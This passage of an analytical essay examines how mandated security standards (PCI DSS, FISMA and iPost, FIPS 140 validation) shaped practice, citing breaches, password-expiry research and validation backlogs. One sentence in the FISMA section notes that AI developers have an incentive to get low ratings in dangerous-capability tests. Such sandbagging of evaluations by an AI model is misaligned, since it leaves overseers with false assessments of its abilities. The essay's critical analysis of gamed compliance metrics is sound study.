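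The thieves used a "sniffer", a program that copies data as it passes through a network. American Banker's *Heartland Breach Highlights Processing's New Data Risks* (2009) places the sniffer in a part of the system where the rules allowed Heartland to keep card data unencrypted. PCI DSS required encryption when data crossed a public network, but not inside a company's own private network. Some retailers encrypted card data before sending it to a processor such as Heartland, and the processor then decrypted it to pass it on.

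Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called this omission "PCI's dirty little secret". *Heartland breach raises questions about PCI standard's effectiveness*, a post by the breach-tracking blogger Dissent (2009), reproduced her comments, including her explanation that a stricter rule would have forced every processor to encrypt. Litan thought that processors, merchants and banks connect in so many ways that encrypting every link would be extremely unwieldy, and that it was more feasible to encrypt card data where it originates. Heartland built an end-to-end encryption system after the breach. Requirement 4 of the 2024 edition still covers only open, public networks.

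Trustwave certified the retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS at the end of September 2013. Weeks later, thieves who had stolen a refrigeration contractor's login put malicious software on Target's tills, and by mid-December they had about 40 million card numbers. A former Target employee told the Star Tribune that Trustwave, besides certifying Target, had essentially taught it how to comply. In official filings, Target warned that it expected investigators to find it non-compliant despite its September certificate. The Star Tribune explained that investigators almost always do so after a breach.

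Trustwave had also passed at least six other companies that later suffered breaches, including Heartland. It approved the card processor RBS WorldPay in July 2008, and about three months later a gang withdrew more than $9.4 million from cash machines around the world in 12 hours. It approved the hosting company Hosting.com in June 2012, and that October thieves broke into a server holding information on more than 15,000 people.

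Trustwave's seven known breached clients, counting Target, are few compared with the thousands of audits it had carried out. The largest assessor will also tend to have the most breached clients, even if its work is no worse than that of others. But seven is a minimum. Visa and Mastercard keep secret which assessor examined which merchant, so the reporters could check only a public list of payment service providers against a database of known breaches.

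### The claim that no compliant company was breached

After the Heartland breach, Visa defended the standard. In a written statement quoted by Dissent (2009) in *Pointer*, it claimed that, according to forensic reviews, "no compromised entity has actually been in full compliance" at the time of its breach. Visa then removed Heartland and RBS WorldPay from its list of compliant companies. Electronic Payments International, a trade magazine, suggested that Visa might be protecting itself against lawsuits, since both processors had been confirmed as compliant when thieves broke in.

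Visa's defence depends on a distinction between passing an assessment, which covers one moment, and being compliant, which the standard requires all year. The distinction is reasonable, since a firm can pass in April, install a badly configured server in May and lose its data in June. But if Heartland's assessors missed a whole data centre, nobody knew whether the company was fully compliant even in April.

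Most firms would fail a sufficiently thorough inspection, whether or not anyone had attacked them. Suppose a standard has 200 rules, and on any given day a careful firm has a 99% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 200 is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. If thieves picked their victims at random from such firms, investigators would find a lapse at about 87% of the victims, even if compliance gave no protection.

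Investigators also look harder than assessors do. An assessor with a week and a sample of systems looks for general problems. A forensic investigator knows that thieves got in and traces their path back to the opening they used. Because the standard has requirements as broad as "develop and maintain secure systems and software", most openings will violate at least one of them.

To show whether compliance protects anyone, Visa would have to report how many similar firms without a breach would fail an equally thorough inspection. It would also have to separate lapses that let thieves in, such as a missing security update, from lapses unrelated to the theft, such as an out-of-date policy document. "Not in full compliance" covers both, but only the first kind is evidence that the standard requires the right things.

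The claim could in principle turn out to be false. Visa's rules allow for a compliant victim, because Visa may waive its charges if the investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before or during the breach. To help keep the investigation independent, Visa's *Data Compromise Reporting Requirements* bar any firm that has assessed the victim in the past three years from investigating. But outsiders seldom see the investigators' reports, so they have to rely on the card companies' accounts of them.

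The card industry counted each breach against the merchant, so no number of breaches could show that a requirement was weak. A contributor to the BreachExchange mailing list complained that a company's compliance seemed to expire shortly before its breach became public. Under the Basel backtest, by contrast, each loss beyond the value-at-risk figure counted against the bank's model unless the bank could explain it.

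Visa maintained that thieves had never succeeded against a fully compliant company. That claim is hard to reconcile even with the Council's own slogan, "Compliance does not equal security," which its spokesman gave to the Star Tribune in 2014. If the slogan is true, thieves should sometimes succeed against such companies.

At a House subcommittee hearing on 31 March 2009, the chair, Yvette Clarke, called it a myth that compliance was enough to keep a company secure. CU Times' *Card Industry Security Standards Draw Heat From Congress* (2009) reported that lawmakers raised the possibility of federal legislation if the industry could not police its own fraud risks.

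### Ninety-day passwords

There is much better evidence about the requirement that users change their passwords every 90 days than about the standard as a whole. Researchers have tested regular password changes directly, and the dates of their findings and of each edition of the rule are public.

Regular password changes have been common practice since at least the 1980s. Guessing a password by computer could take months then, so a change could make the old password useless before an attacker found it. Faster computers weakened this reason. A change was also meant to lock out anyone who had already stolen the old password, and Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested whether it did in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*.

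The University of North Carolina made its staff and students change their passwords every three months and did not let them reuse one within a year. Researchers obtained 51,141 passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, in the scrambled form the university stored them in. Each account had four to 15 successive passwords. The researchers recovered 31,075 of the originals with cracking software and kept the 7,752 accounts in which they had recovered at least one password that the user later replaced.

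For each account, they took one recovered password and tried to find a later one by making small changes to it. Their list of 534 changes included replacing a 1 with a 2, doubling an exclamation mark, capitalising a letter and moving the digits to the front. They applied up to three changes in a row. They used four-fifths of the accounts to work out which changes to try first, then tested that order on the remaining fifth.

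This method found the later password in 41% of accounts, taking less than three seconds per success on average on an ordinary processor of the time. An attacker can guess that fast with, for example, a stolen copy of a file encrypted with the new password. An attacker at a login page gets only a few tries before the system locks the account, but the researchers could still break 17% of accounts with an average of fewer than five guesses. The most successful single change was to replace the first 1 in the password with a 2. Among users who had altered an old password in one of these ways before, the quick search succeeded 63% of the time.

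The sample leaned towards weaker passwords because it left out accounts that the software couldn't crack. If the search would have cracked none of the excluded accounts, the 41% figure would drop to about 31%. The study also had no comparison group without forced changes, so it couldn't test earlier researchers' complaint that frequent changes lead people to choose simpler passwords or write them down.

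The results suggest that expiry offers some protection. An attacker limited to a handful of guesses at a login page would have failed against about 83% of the accounts, so a forced change would have locked out most such attackers. But someone who steals a password at a random point in a 90-day cycle can use it for 45 days on average before it changes, and the thieves at Target needed less than three weeks.

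Zhang and his colleagues concluded that organisations might do better to drop password expiry, perhaps in exchange for asking users to choose a much stronger password. PCI DSS took nearly the opposite approach. Until 31 March 2025 it required only seven characters, changed every 90 days. A user might be willing to memorise one long passphrase, but is unlikely to be willing to memorise four new ones a year. If so, the expiry rule made users less willing to accept the better method, which would be a form of crowding out.

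In June 2017, NIST sided with the researchers but said only that organisations "should not" force periodic password changes, which in its vocabulary discourages a practice without forbidding it. The next revision, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), changed the wording to "shall not", which allows no exceptions for anyone who claims to follow the document. NIST also moved slowly, as that revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments.

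The PCI Security Standards Council first loosened the 90-day rule in version 4.0, in March 2022. Its *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022) lists two changes. A firm can now avoid forced password changes if its systems continuously analyse each account for signs of trouble, such as an unfamiliar device or location, and grant or refuse access accordingly. The text also makes explicit that the rule applies only where a password is the only way to log in.

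This second change matters more in practice because, since 31 March 2025, anyone who logs in to the systems that hold card data has needed multi-factor authentication. This means at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a phone. According to guidance on the PCI Security Standards Council's website, the 90-day rule does not apply to systems that use multi-factor authentication. The rule now matters mainly for less sensitive systems that connect to the card data or affect its security.

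The Council extended the rule in one respect. Companies that provide services to merchants previously had to advise their customers about changing passwords. Since the same date in 2025, a provider whose customers can reach card data with a password alone must either make them change it every 90 days or analyse their accounts continuously.

The two bodies' password rules still differ on almost every point.

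| | NIST, July 2025 | PCI DSS 4.0.1, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 15 characters, or 8 with a second factor | 12 characters, or 8 if the system can't handle 12 |
| Mix of letters and digits | Organisations may not require it | Required |
| Regular changes | Organisations may not require them | Every 90 days or continuous analysis, if the password is the only factor |
| Check against a list of common or stolen passwords | Required | Suggested |

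A federal agency that takes card payments can't follow both NIST and PCI DSS literally, because PCI DSS requires passwords to mix letters and digits and NIST forbids that requirement. The agency can instead use the customised approach in version 4 of PCI DSS, which lets an organisation design its own control to meet a stated objective.

The Council has an argument for departing from NIST's guidelines. PCI DSS notes that NIST wrote them for US federal agencies, and that readers should treat them as a whole because many of their parts depend on each other. This is a fair point about password expiry, which NIST dropped as part of a package with longer passwords, lists of banned passwords and limits on guessing. A merchant that dropped expiry but kept seven-character passwords might end up less secure. But the Council could have adopted the whole package. Instead, its guidance still says that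 regular changes leave an attacker less time to crack a password, without considering how easily the attacker can guess the new password from the old one.

This is stronger evidence that a mandate kept a method in place than anything in the value-at-risk case. Banks had chosen VaR before any regulator asked for it and could run a better model alongside it. Before 2022, a merchant that wanted to follow NIST's advice and drop expiry for password-only accounts had to get its assessor to accept a substitute, and PCI DSS allowed substitutes only where a technical or business constraint prevented the merchant from meeting the requirement. Some merchants would no doubt have kept expiry out of habit, but the rule also required it of those that knew better.

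### The postponed deadline for early TLS

TLS is the encryption protocol that protects data sent between a browser and a website, or between a card terminal and a payment processor. It replaced an older protocol, SSL. Researchers demonstrated an attack on TLS 1.0, the first version, in 2011, and in October 2014 a team at Google published one that broke SSL 3.0. A much stronger version, TLS 1.2, had been available since 2008.

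In April 2015 the Council stopped treating SSL and early TLS as strong encryption and gave merchants until 30 June 2016 to stop relying on them. In December 2015 it moved the deadline to 30 June 2018. The Council said the change was technically simple but had raised business problems for merchants, processors and banks. It exempted card terminals in shops indefinitely if the merchant could show that known attacks did not work on them.

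For almost seven years after the first attack, a merchant could use TLS 1.0 and still pass. PCI DSS required regular password changes, but it never required TLS 1.0. Merchants could switch to TLS 1.2 at any time, and the deadline pushed the slower ones to do so. The deadline came late partly because some merchants had to replace equipment and risked turning away customers with old browsers. Dropping forced password changes costs almost nothing, yet the Council took twelve years after the 2010 study to offer an alternative.

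### What the standard did for firms with no security

PCI DSS was not aimed mainly at companies with good security teams. Clarke told the 2009 hearing that the standards were not worthless and served some purpose where no other requirements existed (Dark Reading, *House subcommittee hearing highlights rift between retailers, credit card firms over PCI*, 2009). The day after Heartland announced its breach, Hines argued in *Heartland Wakeup Call* (2009) that the standard had done much to force companies to improve their defences. He worked for a maker of security testing software, which gains from such rules.

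A simple requirement can help a firm that has done nothing about security. For example, PCI DSS bars merchants from keeping the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe, its verification code or its PIN after a payment has gone through, even in encrypted form. Thieves can use the stripe data to make counterfeit cards. A shop that had been saving all this data, perhaps because its software did so by default, becomes a much less attractive target once it stops, and stopping takes no security expertise.

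The card companies also promoted the standard to small merchants, who were the least likely to have security staff. In May 2007 Visa told American acquirers to identify the security risks among their small merchants and teach them about PCI DSS. Visa later reported that every active American acquirer had submitted a plan. Plans are weak evidence of better security, and Visa was reporting on its own programme, but without the mandate acquirers would have had much less reason to raise security with small merchants.

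Retailers thought the card companies had chosen the wrong remedy. David Hogan of the National Retail Federation told the 2009 hearing that the companies should stop requiring merchants to store card data. Retail IT Insights' *NRF Calls PCI Standards 'Elaborate Patch'* reports his argument that it made more sense to keep the data in a few secure places than to expect millions of merchants to lock it up. His members would have saved money, but his proposal was also a better method that was available at the time. Litan estimated that companies were spending billions on PCI compliance, although neither she nor Hogan showed that the money would otherwise have gone toward storing less data.

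It is still unclear to anyone outside the card companies whether compliant merchants suffer fewer breaches than similar merchants who don't comply. Breach notification laws make many of the thefts public, but the records of which merchants passed, and when, are private. Visa and Mastercard have those records and also receive reports of breaches, so they could make the comparison.

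## Federal security paperwork under FISMA

Under the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which Congress passed in 2002 and updated in 2014, inspectors general rate US federal agencies' computer security every year. Congress's auditors publish the results, so agencies have less room to hide failures than merchants, which can usually keep a failed PCI DSS assessment quiet. Critics blamed the law for large amounts of paperwork that was out of date before anyone read it. Its defenders thought the law was sound but that agencies had never properly carried it out.

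### From a law to a filing system

The *Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002* required each agency to protect its information in proportion to the risk, but left most technical decisions, including the choice of security products, to the agency. Each agency had to keep an inventory of its systems and test the controls on every one at least once a year, or more often if the risk called for it. It also had to report every year to Congress and to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. An inspector general or outside auditor had to test a sample of its systems.

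Much of the paperwork came from an older OMB instruction. Appendix III of OMB's Circular A-130 told agencies to review the security of each system at least every three years and to have a manager authorise its use in writing. This process became known as certification and accreditation. In July 2003 OMB told agencies that every system, old or new, had to go through it. Forman (2003), in *Guidance to Assist Agencies with Certification and Accreditation Efforts*, described the steps:

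1. The agency assesses the risks to a system and decides how sensitive its data are.
2. Staff write a security plan, which covers emergencies and responses to attacks.
3. Technicians install the security controls and test them.
4. A reviewer certifies the system and documents the tests and their results. The agency lists whatever still needs fixing, with dates.
5. A senior official reads some or all of these documents and decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the system.

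Most systems needed an independent reviewer. After the official signed the accreditation, the agency was supposed to keep checking the controls until the next full review, a phase Forman's note already called "continuous monitoring". But OMB judged agencies by the share of systems accredited, which it tracked through their annual FISMA reports, and it treated systems without full accreditation as "at-risk".

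That share rose from 47% in 2002 to 95% in 2009, Kundra (2010) testified to a House subcommittee as the government's chief information officer, in *Federal Information Security*. When it passed 90% in fiscal 2007, OMB called this a milestone and aimed for 100%, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

A House committee added public grades based on the FISMA reports of agencies and their inspectors general, according to House Oversight Committee Republicans' *FISMA Grades*. The government as a whole got a D+ for 2005 in the House Government Reform Committee's *Sixth Report Card on Computer Security at Federal Departments and Agencies* (2006). Two years later it got a C. John Gilligan, the Air Force's chief information officer when FISMA passed, thought the grades rewarded things that were easy to measure but had little to do with security. Route Fifty's *Consensus is growing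 for the reform of flawed FISMA* (2010) reports his view that reporting had used up staff and money while doing little for security.

### What the State Department paid

The State Department became the standard example of this waste. Kundra told the subcommittee on 24 March 2010 that over six years the department had spent $133 million on 95,000 pages of security documentation, enough to fill 50 feet of shelving. The documents covered about 150 major systems and cost roughly $1,400 a page. John Streufert, State's chief information security officer, had given nearly the same figures in a report by Route Fifty (2009), putting the total at $130 million.

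The two accounts agree, though Kundra's numbers probably also came from the State Department. A senator quoted at the same hearing put the cost of three years of the department's reports at $38 million, or about $13 million a year. Kundra's total works out to $22 million a year. The two figures may cover different costs.

State spent nearly $900,000 on each system and about 2% of what was then its yearly technology budget. These figures are more useful than the price per page, which depends on the length of the reports. Much of the money presumably paid people to inspect systems, and writing up the same inspections in half as many pages would have doubled the price per page to $2,800.

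The department got little for this. Kundra said the documents were often out of date within days. State received four Fs and a D- in the first five years of grading, according to Redmondmag's *Fight Over Windows Based Security Protocol* (2011). The department's inspector general found that State had certified far fewer systems than the 92% it reported, and that staff at overseas posts were unsure how to install security patches, which fix known software flaws. Installing them is among the most basic security tasks.

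The Foreign Service Journal (2005) also reported that 155 staff carried out State's first round of certification, many of them on loan from Diplomatic Security, the bureau that monitors the department's network for intruders. The loans are better evidence than a budget total that certification drew staff away from other security work, although nobody recorded what those people would otherwise have been doing.

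Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, which trains security technicians, made the broadest claims about crowding out. Paller (2010) testified in *Federal Information Security* that agencies had put off security investments to buy binders of reports. He also said that contractors paid 50 to 80% more to writers who knew a few words about security than to the people who secured the systems. He gave no source for the pay figures, and his institute had an interest in the standing of technicians.

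Paller's example of a November 2009 audit is more persuasive. The auditors had not tested how quickly the agency would notice an unauthorised computer on its network, or whether its defences would block a standard set of harmless mock attacks. Both tests measure what a defence does, which an auditor cannot learn from a security plan that records only the agency's intentions.

### iPost

In 2008 the State Department began scanning its computers automatically and grading the results. Its iPost software collected data from tools the department already ran on its main unclassified network. *State Has Taken Steps to Implement a Continuous Monitoring Application* (2011), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists ten things iPost scored, with more points meaning more risk.

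| What iPost looked for | Points, as of August 2010 |
|---|---|
| Known software flaw | Up to 10 each, by severity |
| Missing patch | 3, 6, 9 or 10 each, by severity |
| Failure to use a required security setting | Under 1 each on one iPost screen |
| Out-of-date antivirus file | 6 a day, after six days' grace |
| Missing or unapproved version of a standard program | 5 each |
| User password more than 60 days old | 1 a day |
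| Computer's own password more than 35 days old | 1 a day |
| Management software not reporting properly | 100, plus 10 a day, after a grace period |
| No scan for flaws in 15 days | 5, plus 1 a week |
| No check of settings in 30 days | 5, plus 1 every 15 days |

A computer missing one critical patch and two medium ones, with one unapproved program, would score 10 + 6 + 6 + 5 = 27. iPost averaged the computers' scores at each embassy or office, so that large and small sites could compete fairly, and converted the averages into letter grades from A+ to F. Local administrators could see which fixes would lower their score most, and senior managers received the grades every month. A site with a C- or worse for three months in a row was supposed to get a warning letter.

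In the first year, to July 2009, scores fell by nearly 90% at overseas sites and 89% at domestic ones, according to Streufert (2010), in *Federal Information Security*. They then levelled off, and State decided to make the same grades three times harder to earn by the end of fiscal 2010. Redmondmag reports Streufert's estimate that the cost of certification and accreditation fell by more than 60%. If that is right, State had been spending far more than it needed to meet the requirement.

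Administrators used iPost. In GAO's survey, 31 of 40 respondents looked at it at least once a week, and 16 of the 20 who had changed how they rolled out patches said it had influenced them. The sample did not represent all of State's sites, but some respondents reported making decisions because of a measurement. Neither Kundra nor Streufert described anyone using the 95,000 pages that way.

### What GAO criticised

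GAO thought iPost had improved security but objected to treating its scores as a measure of the department's risk. The program covered only Windows computers, although the network also had about 5,000 routers and switches. It scored things that State's existing tools could measure, and Gilligan had made the same complaint about the congressional grades. State could not show how far the points reflected the likelihood of an attack or the harm one would do.

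The scans were also unreliable. iPost was supposed to check every Windows computer for flaws every seven days. GAO looked at 120 weekly scans from 15 sites in the summer of 2010. Only 7% reached every computer at the site, and 28% reached fewer than 40%. A computer the scanner had missed for 15 days got 5 penalty points, half as many as for one missing critical patch, so a site could get a better score by leaving a computer unscanned than by letting the scanner find its flaws.

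A site's score could fall without anyone fixing anything. When State adopted a new scanner that scored flaws differently, it curved the results to avoid penalising sites. It also moved points from one office to another when a local administrator had no power to fix a problem. GAO warned that a lower score did not necessarily mean less risk. Yet when Diane Watson, the subcommittee's chair, opened the 2010 hearing, she described the drop in scores as a cut of nearly 90% in State's "risk exposure".

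iPost replaced the paperwork but kept an outdated method, password expiry. It added a point for each day that a user's password was more than 60 days old, unless the account required a smart card. This was stricter than the 90-day rule in PCI DSS, and the State Department was using it in 2010, the year Zhang and colleagues published their study of password expiry.

GAO's most revealing criticism was that State did not use iPost's results to update the network's official security plan, its assessment report or its list of problems to fix. A senior official relies on these documents when authorising a system, so the department kept its formal decisions separate from its current information. GAO recommended connecting the two, and State disagreed without giving a reason. GAO also recommended that State document how it kept iPost's data accurate. State answered that more documentation was "of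 questionable value" because its systems changed so often. Dark Reading's *State Department, Auditors Clash On IT Security Monitoring* reports the department's argument that it would have to document hundreds of software changes a week.

Both sides had a point. A document that is wrong within a week is a poor use of money, but GAO found that State had left some weaknesses unfixed for a year or more without a written plan for dealing with them. A person, rather than a scanner, has to decide whether to accept such risks.

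### Continuous monitoring becomes policy

The Department of Homeland Security used State's iPost as one basis for a model that other agencies could copy. OMB launched an online reporting tool in October 2009, and in 2010 it listed continuous monitoring among the areas for inspectors general to assess.

Congress replaced most of the 2002 law with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of December 2014, which required OMB to rewrite Circular A-130. The White House and Homeland Security had been urging agencies to move towards continuous monitoring for years, but the circular still called for a review every three years that auditors could check. OMB dropped that requirement on 28 July 2016, as Federal News Network's *Cyber checklist is dead, long-live the new A-130* reported. The change came seven years after the end of State's first year of scoring.

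The old circular had let agencies ask OMB, the office that counted the paperwork, to waive it. Glenn Schlarman, who had worked at OMB for ten years, said no agency had ever done so in his experience.

Some former officials doubted that the habit would change. Frank Reeder, who spent 22 years at OMB, noted that agencies still had to follow NIST's full catalogue of security controls, which he compared to complying with an encyclopedia. He thought the outcome depended on whether auditors would accept an agency's own judgement of its risks. Mark Forman, who had signed the 2003 note, said he had often seen system owners answer the risk questions, learn that their answers would require stronger controls, and change the answers. AI developers have a similar incentive to get low ratings in tests for dangerous abilities.

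### The breach at the personnel office

In mid-2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most federal background checks, disclosed that intruders had stolen personnel records on 4.2 million people and, in a separate theft, background-check records on 21.5 million, some of which included fingerprints.

OPM's inspector general had warned about the agency's security for years. Its FISMA audit of November 2014 found that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were running without it, and it advised OPM's director to consider shutting such systems down. The audit also found that OPM had no complete list of its servers, databases and network devices, and that none of its 47 major applications required a smart card to log in. By then the intruders had copied the background-check files, although OPM did not discover this until the following spring.

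A missing signature on an authorisation does not let anyone into a network. The lack of smart cards mattered more, because the intruders had used a contractor's stolen login. The audit reported this weakness, which a count of authorised systems would have missed, so the yearly evaluation that FISMA required had worked as a warning.

The House report card gave OPM an A+ for 2005, up from a C- the year before. That grade is weak evidence about OPM's security in 2014, but an agency can improve its paperwork far more in one year than it can usually improve its security.

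### The case for the law

Gregory Wilshusen, GAO's director of information security issues, told the 2010 hearing that an underlying cause of the weaknesses was that agencies had not fully or effectively implemented the programmes FISMA required. In the hearing record, published by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform as *Federal Information Security* (2011), Gary Guissanie of the Pentagon argued that failures to implement the law did not by themselves justify major changes to it, and that strict testing before a system goes into use remained essential.

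The text of the law supports this view. The 2002 act required testing at least once a year, so it allowed agencies to scan their computers every day. State built iPost while the original law was in force, and Streufert told Congress that iPost supplemented FISMA reporting. Route Fifty's *FISMA* argues that State would probably not have succeeded without an accurate inventory of its systems, which was one of the law's first requirements. In *How about a little love for FISMA?*, Jackson quotes Matthew Scholl of NIST as saying that the congressional scorecards "are not FISMA at all". Scholl also credited the law with establishing security officers and incident response at every agency.

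The critics' best evidence concerns the three-year review, OMB's count of accredited systems and the grades, all of which officials built around the law. OMB could have changed its own circular without waiting for Congress, so this evidence suggests that the weak method stayed in place mainly because of that circular, which few people outside government had heard of. The iPost case also suggests that the mandate slowed better methods more than it blocked them, because State found the money and staff for one but had to keep producing the documents as well.

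Still, the argument that agencies never carried out the law has the same weakness as Visa's defence of PCI DSS. Watson told the 2010 hearing that 23 of 24 major agencies had weaknesses in their security programmes, so almost any agency that is breached will turn out to have carried out the law poorly. A law that nearly every agency fails to carry out for years may also require too much, or give agency managers too little reason to try.

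GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) found that inspectors general had rated the security programmes of 15 of 23 civilian agencies ineffective in fiscal 2022, eight years after the new law. The inspectors general blamed problems such as weak management accountability and gaps in standards, which fits the view that agencies are at fault. But agencies and inspectors general also told GAO that some of the measures did not accurately reflect agencies' security, and they wanted measures that took account of risk, staffing and agency size. GAO recommended that OMB revise the measures, and OMB neither agreed nor disagreed.

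## Validation queues for cryptographic modules under FIPS 140

FISMA let agencies choose most of their own security products, but encryption is an exception. An agency that has to encrypt data must use a cryptographic module certified under FIPS 140, the federal standard for such modules. NIST regards data encrypted any other way as "unprotected plaintext", according to its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. This applies even if the uncertified product encrypts better than the certified one.

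### From laboratory to certificate

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, signs messages and creates or stores keys. It can be a software library, a chip or a whole device. The modules awaiting certificates in November 2026 included solid-state drives, routers, radios and security devices for postage meters.

The current edition, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from an international standard that covers 11 areas and has four security levels. A module must use approved algorithms, implement them correctly, test itself when it starts up and be able to erase its keys. From level 2 up, hardware must also resist or respond to physical tampering. The standard does not cover the application that calls the module or the people who manage its keys, as 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) points out.

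NIST and Canada's cyber security agency run the validation programme, which began in July 1995. Before then each government office judged encryption products for itself, so each needed its own experts, and vendors had to satisfy one office after another. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) sets out the process that replaced this:

1. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory and gives it the module and its documentation.
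2. The laboratory compares the output of the algorithms with known answers and tests the module against each requirement. If it finds a fault, the vendor has to correct it.
3. The laboratory sends its report to the programme and pays a fee. The report then waits for a reviewer.
4. Government reviewers send comments, and the laboratory answers them with the vendor's help. This can take several rounds.
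5. The programme publishes a certificate, normally valid for five years, that names the module's version and the configuration the laboratory tested.

Billing alone typically added about 60 days to validation in 2024 unless the laboratory asked for the invoice early, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024).

Vendors choose and pay the laboratory, just as merchants choose and pay their PCI DSS assessors. But NIST has more control over its laboratories than the card industry has over its assessors. Government reviewers normally examine each report, and NIST can charge a laboratory extra for a poor one. A laboratory can also lose its accreditation.

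### Patched or validated

A certificate covers only one version of a module, so when a vendor fixes a security flaw, the new version is not certified. The buyer then has to choose between the certified version and the fixed one. NIST calls this a dilemma and acknowledges that its process "does not permit rapid implementation of these updates while maintaining a validated status".

For example, OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many websites and products use, released version 3.1.2 in 2023, and NIST certified that version's cryptographic module in March 2025. The certificate lasts until 10 March 2030. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists 57 security flaws that became known in various versions of the library after the 3.1.2 release. Only five affect the certified module, because OpenSSL keeps it separate from the rest of the library. Users can update the rest without changing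 the module.

One of the five, CVE-2024-13176, concerns ECDSA, a common method of signing data. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) The time the module takes to produce a signature depends slightly on secret values, so an attacker who can measure it precisely may learn something about the key. OpenSSL had fixed the flaw in all its supported versions by April 2025, but the certified module remained unchanged. OpenSSL advised people who needed the certificate to avoid ECDSA signatures wherever an attacker could be running software in the same data centre, but cloud customers usually don't know who else is in the data centre.

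The other four flaws are easier to avoid, because a programmer can add a check before calling the module. But many organisations buy finished products and cannot change the code. They have to wait for the manufacturer, as Hurst (2026) explains in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*

OpenSSL released version 3.5 in April 2025. After laboratory testing, it submitted the module from version 3.5.4 for government review that October (OpenSSL (2025)). NIST issued the certificate in November 2026, about 19 months after the release. Meanwhile, OpenSSL fixed two more flaws that affected the module, in versions 3.5.6 and 3.5.7. NIST lets vendors add some fixes during review, so the certificate at least covered a recent version, 3.5.9. For most of those 19 months, anyone who wanted a certified module from OpenSSL itself had to use one with a known flaw in its signatures.

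NIST does offer lighter routes for modules that already have a certificate. The manual describes twelve kinds of submission in all, and these matter most for fixes and updates:

| Submission | What the vendor may change | Testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-security change | Code that does not affect the FIPS 140 requirements | Only the requirements the change touches | Same certificate, same end date |
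| CVE fix | Only what the fix requires | Affected requirements and a reduced set of standard tests | Same certificate, same end date, old version removed |
| New operating environment | The platforms on which the module runs | Full set of standard retests | Same certificate, same end date |
| Update | Less than 30% of the security features | Affected requirements and full set of standard retests | New certificate, new five-year term |
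| Full submission | Anything | Everything | New certificate, new five-year term |

Full submissions and updates share the main queue. Other submission types go into separate queues that NIST expects to move faster. A vendor using the CVE route also doesn't have to meet guidance NIST has published since the original certificate, which removes one common reason to put off a fix.

Once NIST accepts a fixed version through the CVE route, it normally removes the old version from the certificate and treats it as "in essence, Revoked". Customers who have not yet installed the fix are then using an uncertified product. This pressures them to update, but a vendor whose customers update slowly may prefer to leave the certificate alone and publish a workaround.

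*Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, another post on Hurst's blog, Unmitigated Risk, examined 415 validated modules and found no recorded public update for 324 of them (78%). One reader, Peter Hesse, blamed the rules, saying a vendor that changes its code may face high costs and a wait of a year or more. That is plausible, but the figure is not enough to confirm it, because some modules may have been too new to need a fix and some vendors may have shipped patched versions without seeking validation for them. The May 2025 manual also qualified changes after validation with the words "once supported by the CMVP", so some of the lighter routes may not have been open yet.

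### FedRAMP changes the order of priorities

In January 2025, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, gave providers clearer permission to patch by adopting a policy that gives priority to fixing known flaws (FedRAMP, *Focusing on Delivery*, 2025). A provider can use only validated versions of a module, or it can follow an "update stream" of newer versions of a validated module. When a provider cannot have both validation and freedom from known flaws, FedRAMP generally prefers the patched software.

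The policy still requires vendors' new versions to be sent to the validation programme. SafeLogic's *FedRAMP and FIPS 140 Compliance* quotes a rule that providers must keep evidence that updated major versions were sent within six months of release.

The policy change allows a before-and-after comparison that is missing for most mandated methods. In August 2025 Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes an encryption library, began offering patched versions of its certified modules, citing the new policy. Coggill (2025), in *The role of FIPS 140-3 in the latest FedRAMP guidance*, wrote that the old restrictions had prevented organisations from applying critical security updates. He writes for Canonical, which sells support for the Ubuntu operating system, and both companies benefit from selling updates. Still, the change in what Bouncy Castle offered soon after the policy changed is good evidence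 that the old policy had been holding it back.

FedRAMP kept the update stream in its consolidated rules for 2026. In October 2026 it clarified that the permission to use the stream does not cover new algorithms. A provider may install a patched version of a certified module, but any algorithm the new version adds that has not gone through validation still counts as unvalidated under FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026).

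### The queue

During the move to FIPS 140-3, NIST warned that it had limited staff and a growing queue. It expected this to continue well into 2021, according to its *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. In June 2022 it posted a notice of a "significant backlog" and encouraged people to use modules that already had certificates.

On 6 June 2024 NIST began issuing interim validations to modules that laboratories had submitted before 1 January of that year. An interim certificate lasts two years instead of five, and NIST issues it after reviewing less itself and relying more on the laboratory's report. The vendor has to make a further submission to get the full term. NIST credits the measure with greatly speeding up its work, but the measure shifted part of the checking to laboratories, which vendors pay. The first interim certificates began to expire in June 2026, so some of the postponed work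 returned just as the older FIPS 140-2 certificates were about to lose their active status.

In July 2026 FedRAMP counted 614 modules with full FIPS 140-3 certification, 285 in active review and 234 in laboratory testing. The official list of modules in process had 181 entries on 30 November 2026. If the 285 figure came from the same list, the queue shrank by more than a third in four months.

NIST publishes the status of each entry, which gives an idea of who is holding things up:

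| Status on 30 November 2026 | Modules |
|---|---|
| Under review | 69 |
| Laboratory has to answer comments | 52 |
| Government has to respond to the laboratory's answers | 19 |
| Waiting for a first review | 13 |
| Waiting for a resubmission | 13 |
| Payment or final checks | 6 |
| Details withheld | 9 |

More than a third of the modules with a published status were waiting for a laboratory's answer or a resubmission, so adding government reviewers would not clear the whole queue. The dates show when each module entered its current stage, so the total wait since the laboratory submitted it is often longer than it looks. Four entries for solid-state drives had been waiting for a first review since 2025, one since 8 August. A review cannot start until the laboratory has paid, so the list does not show who was responsible for those delays.

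### The end of the FIPS 140-2 certificates

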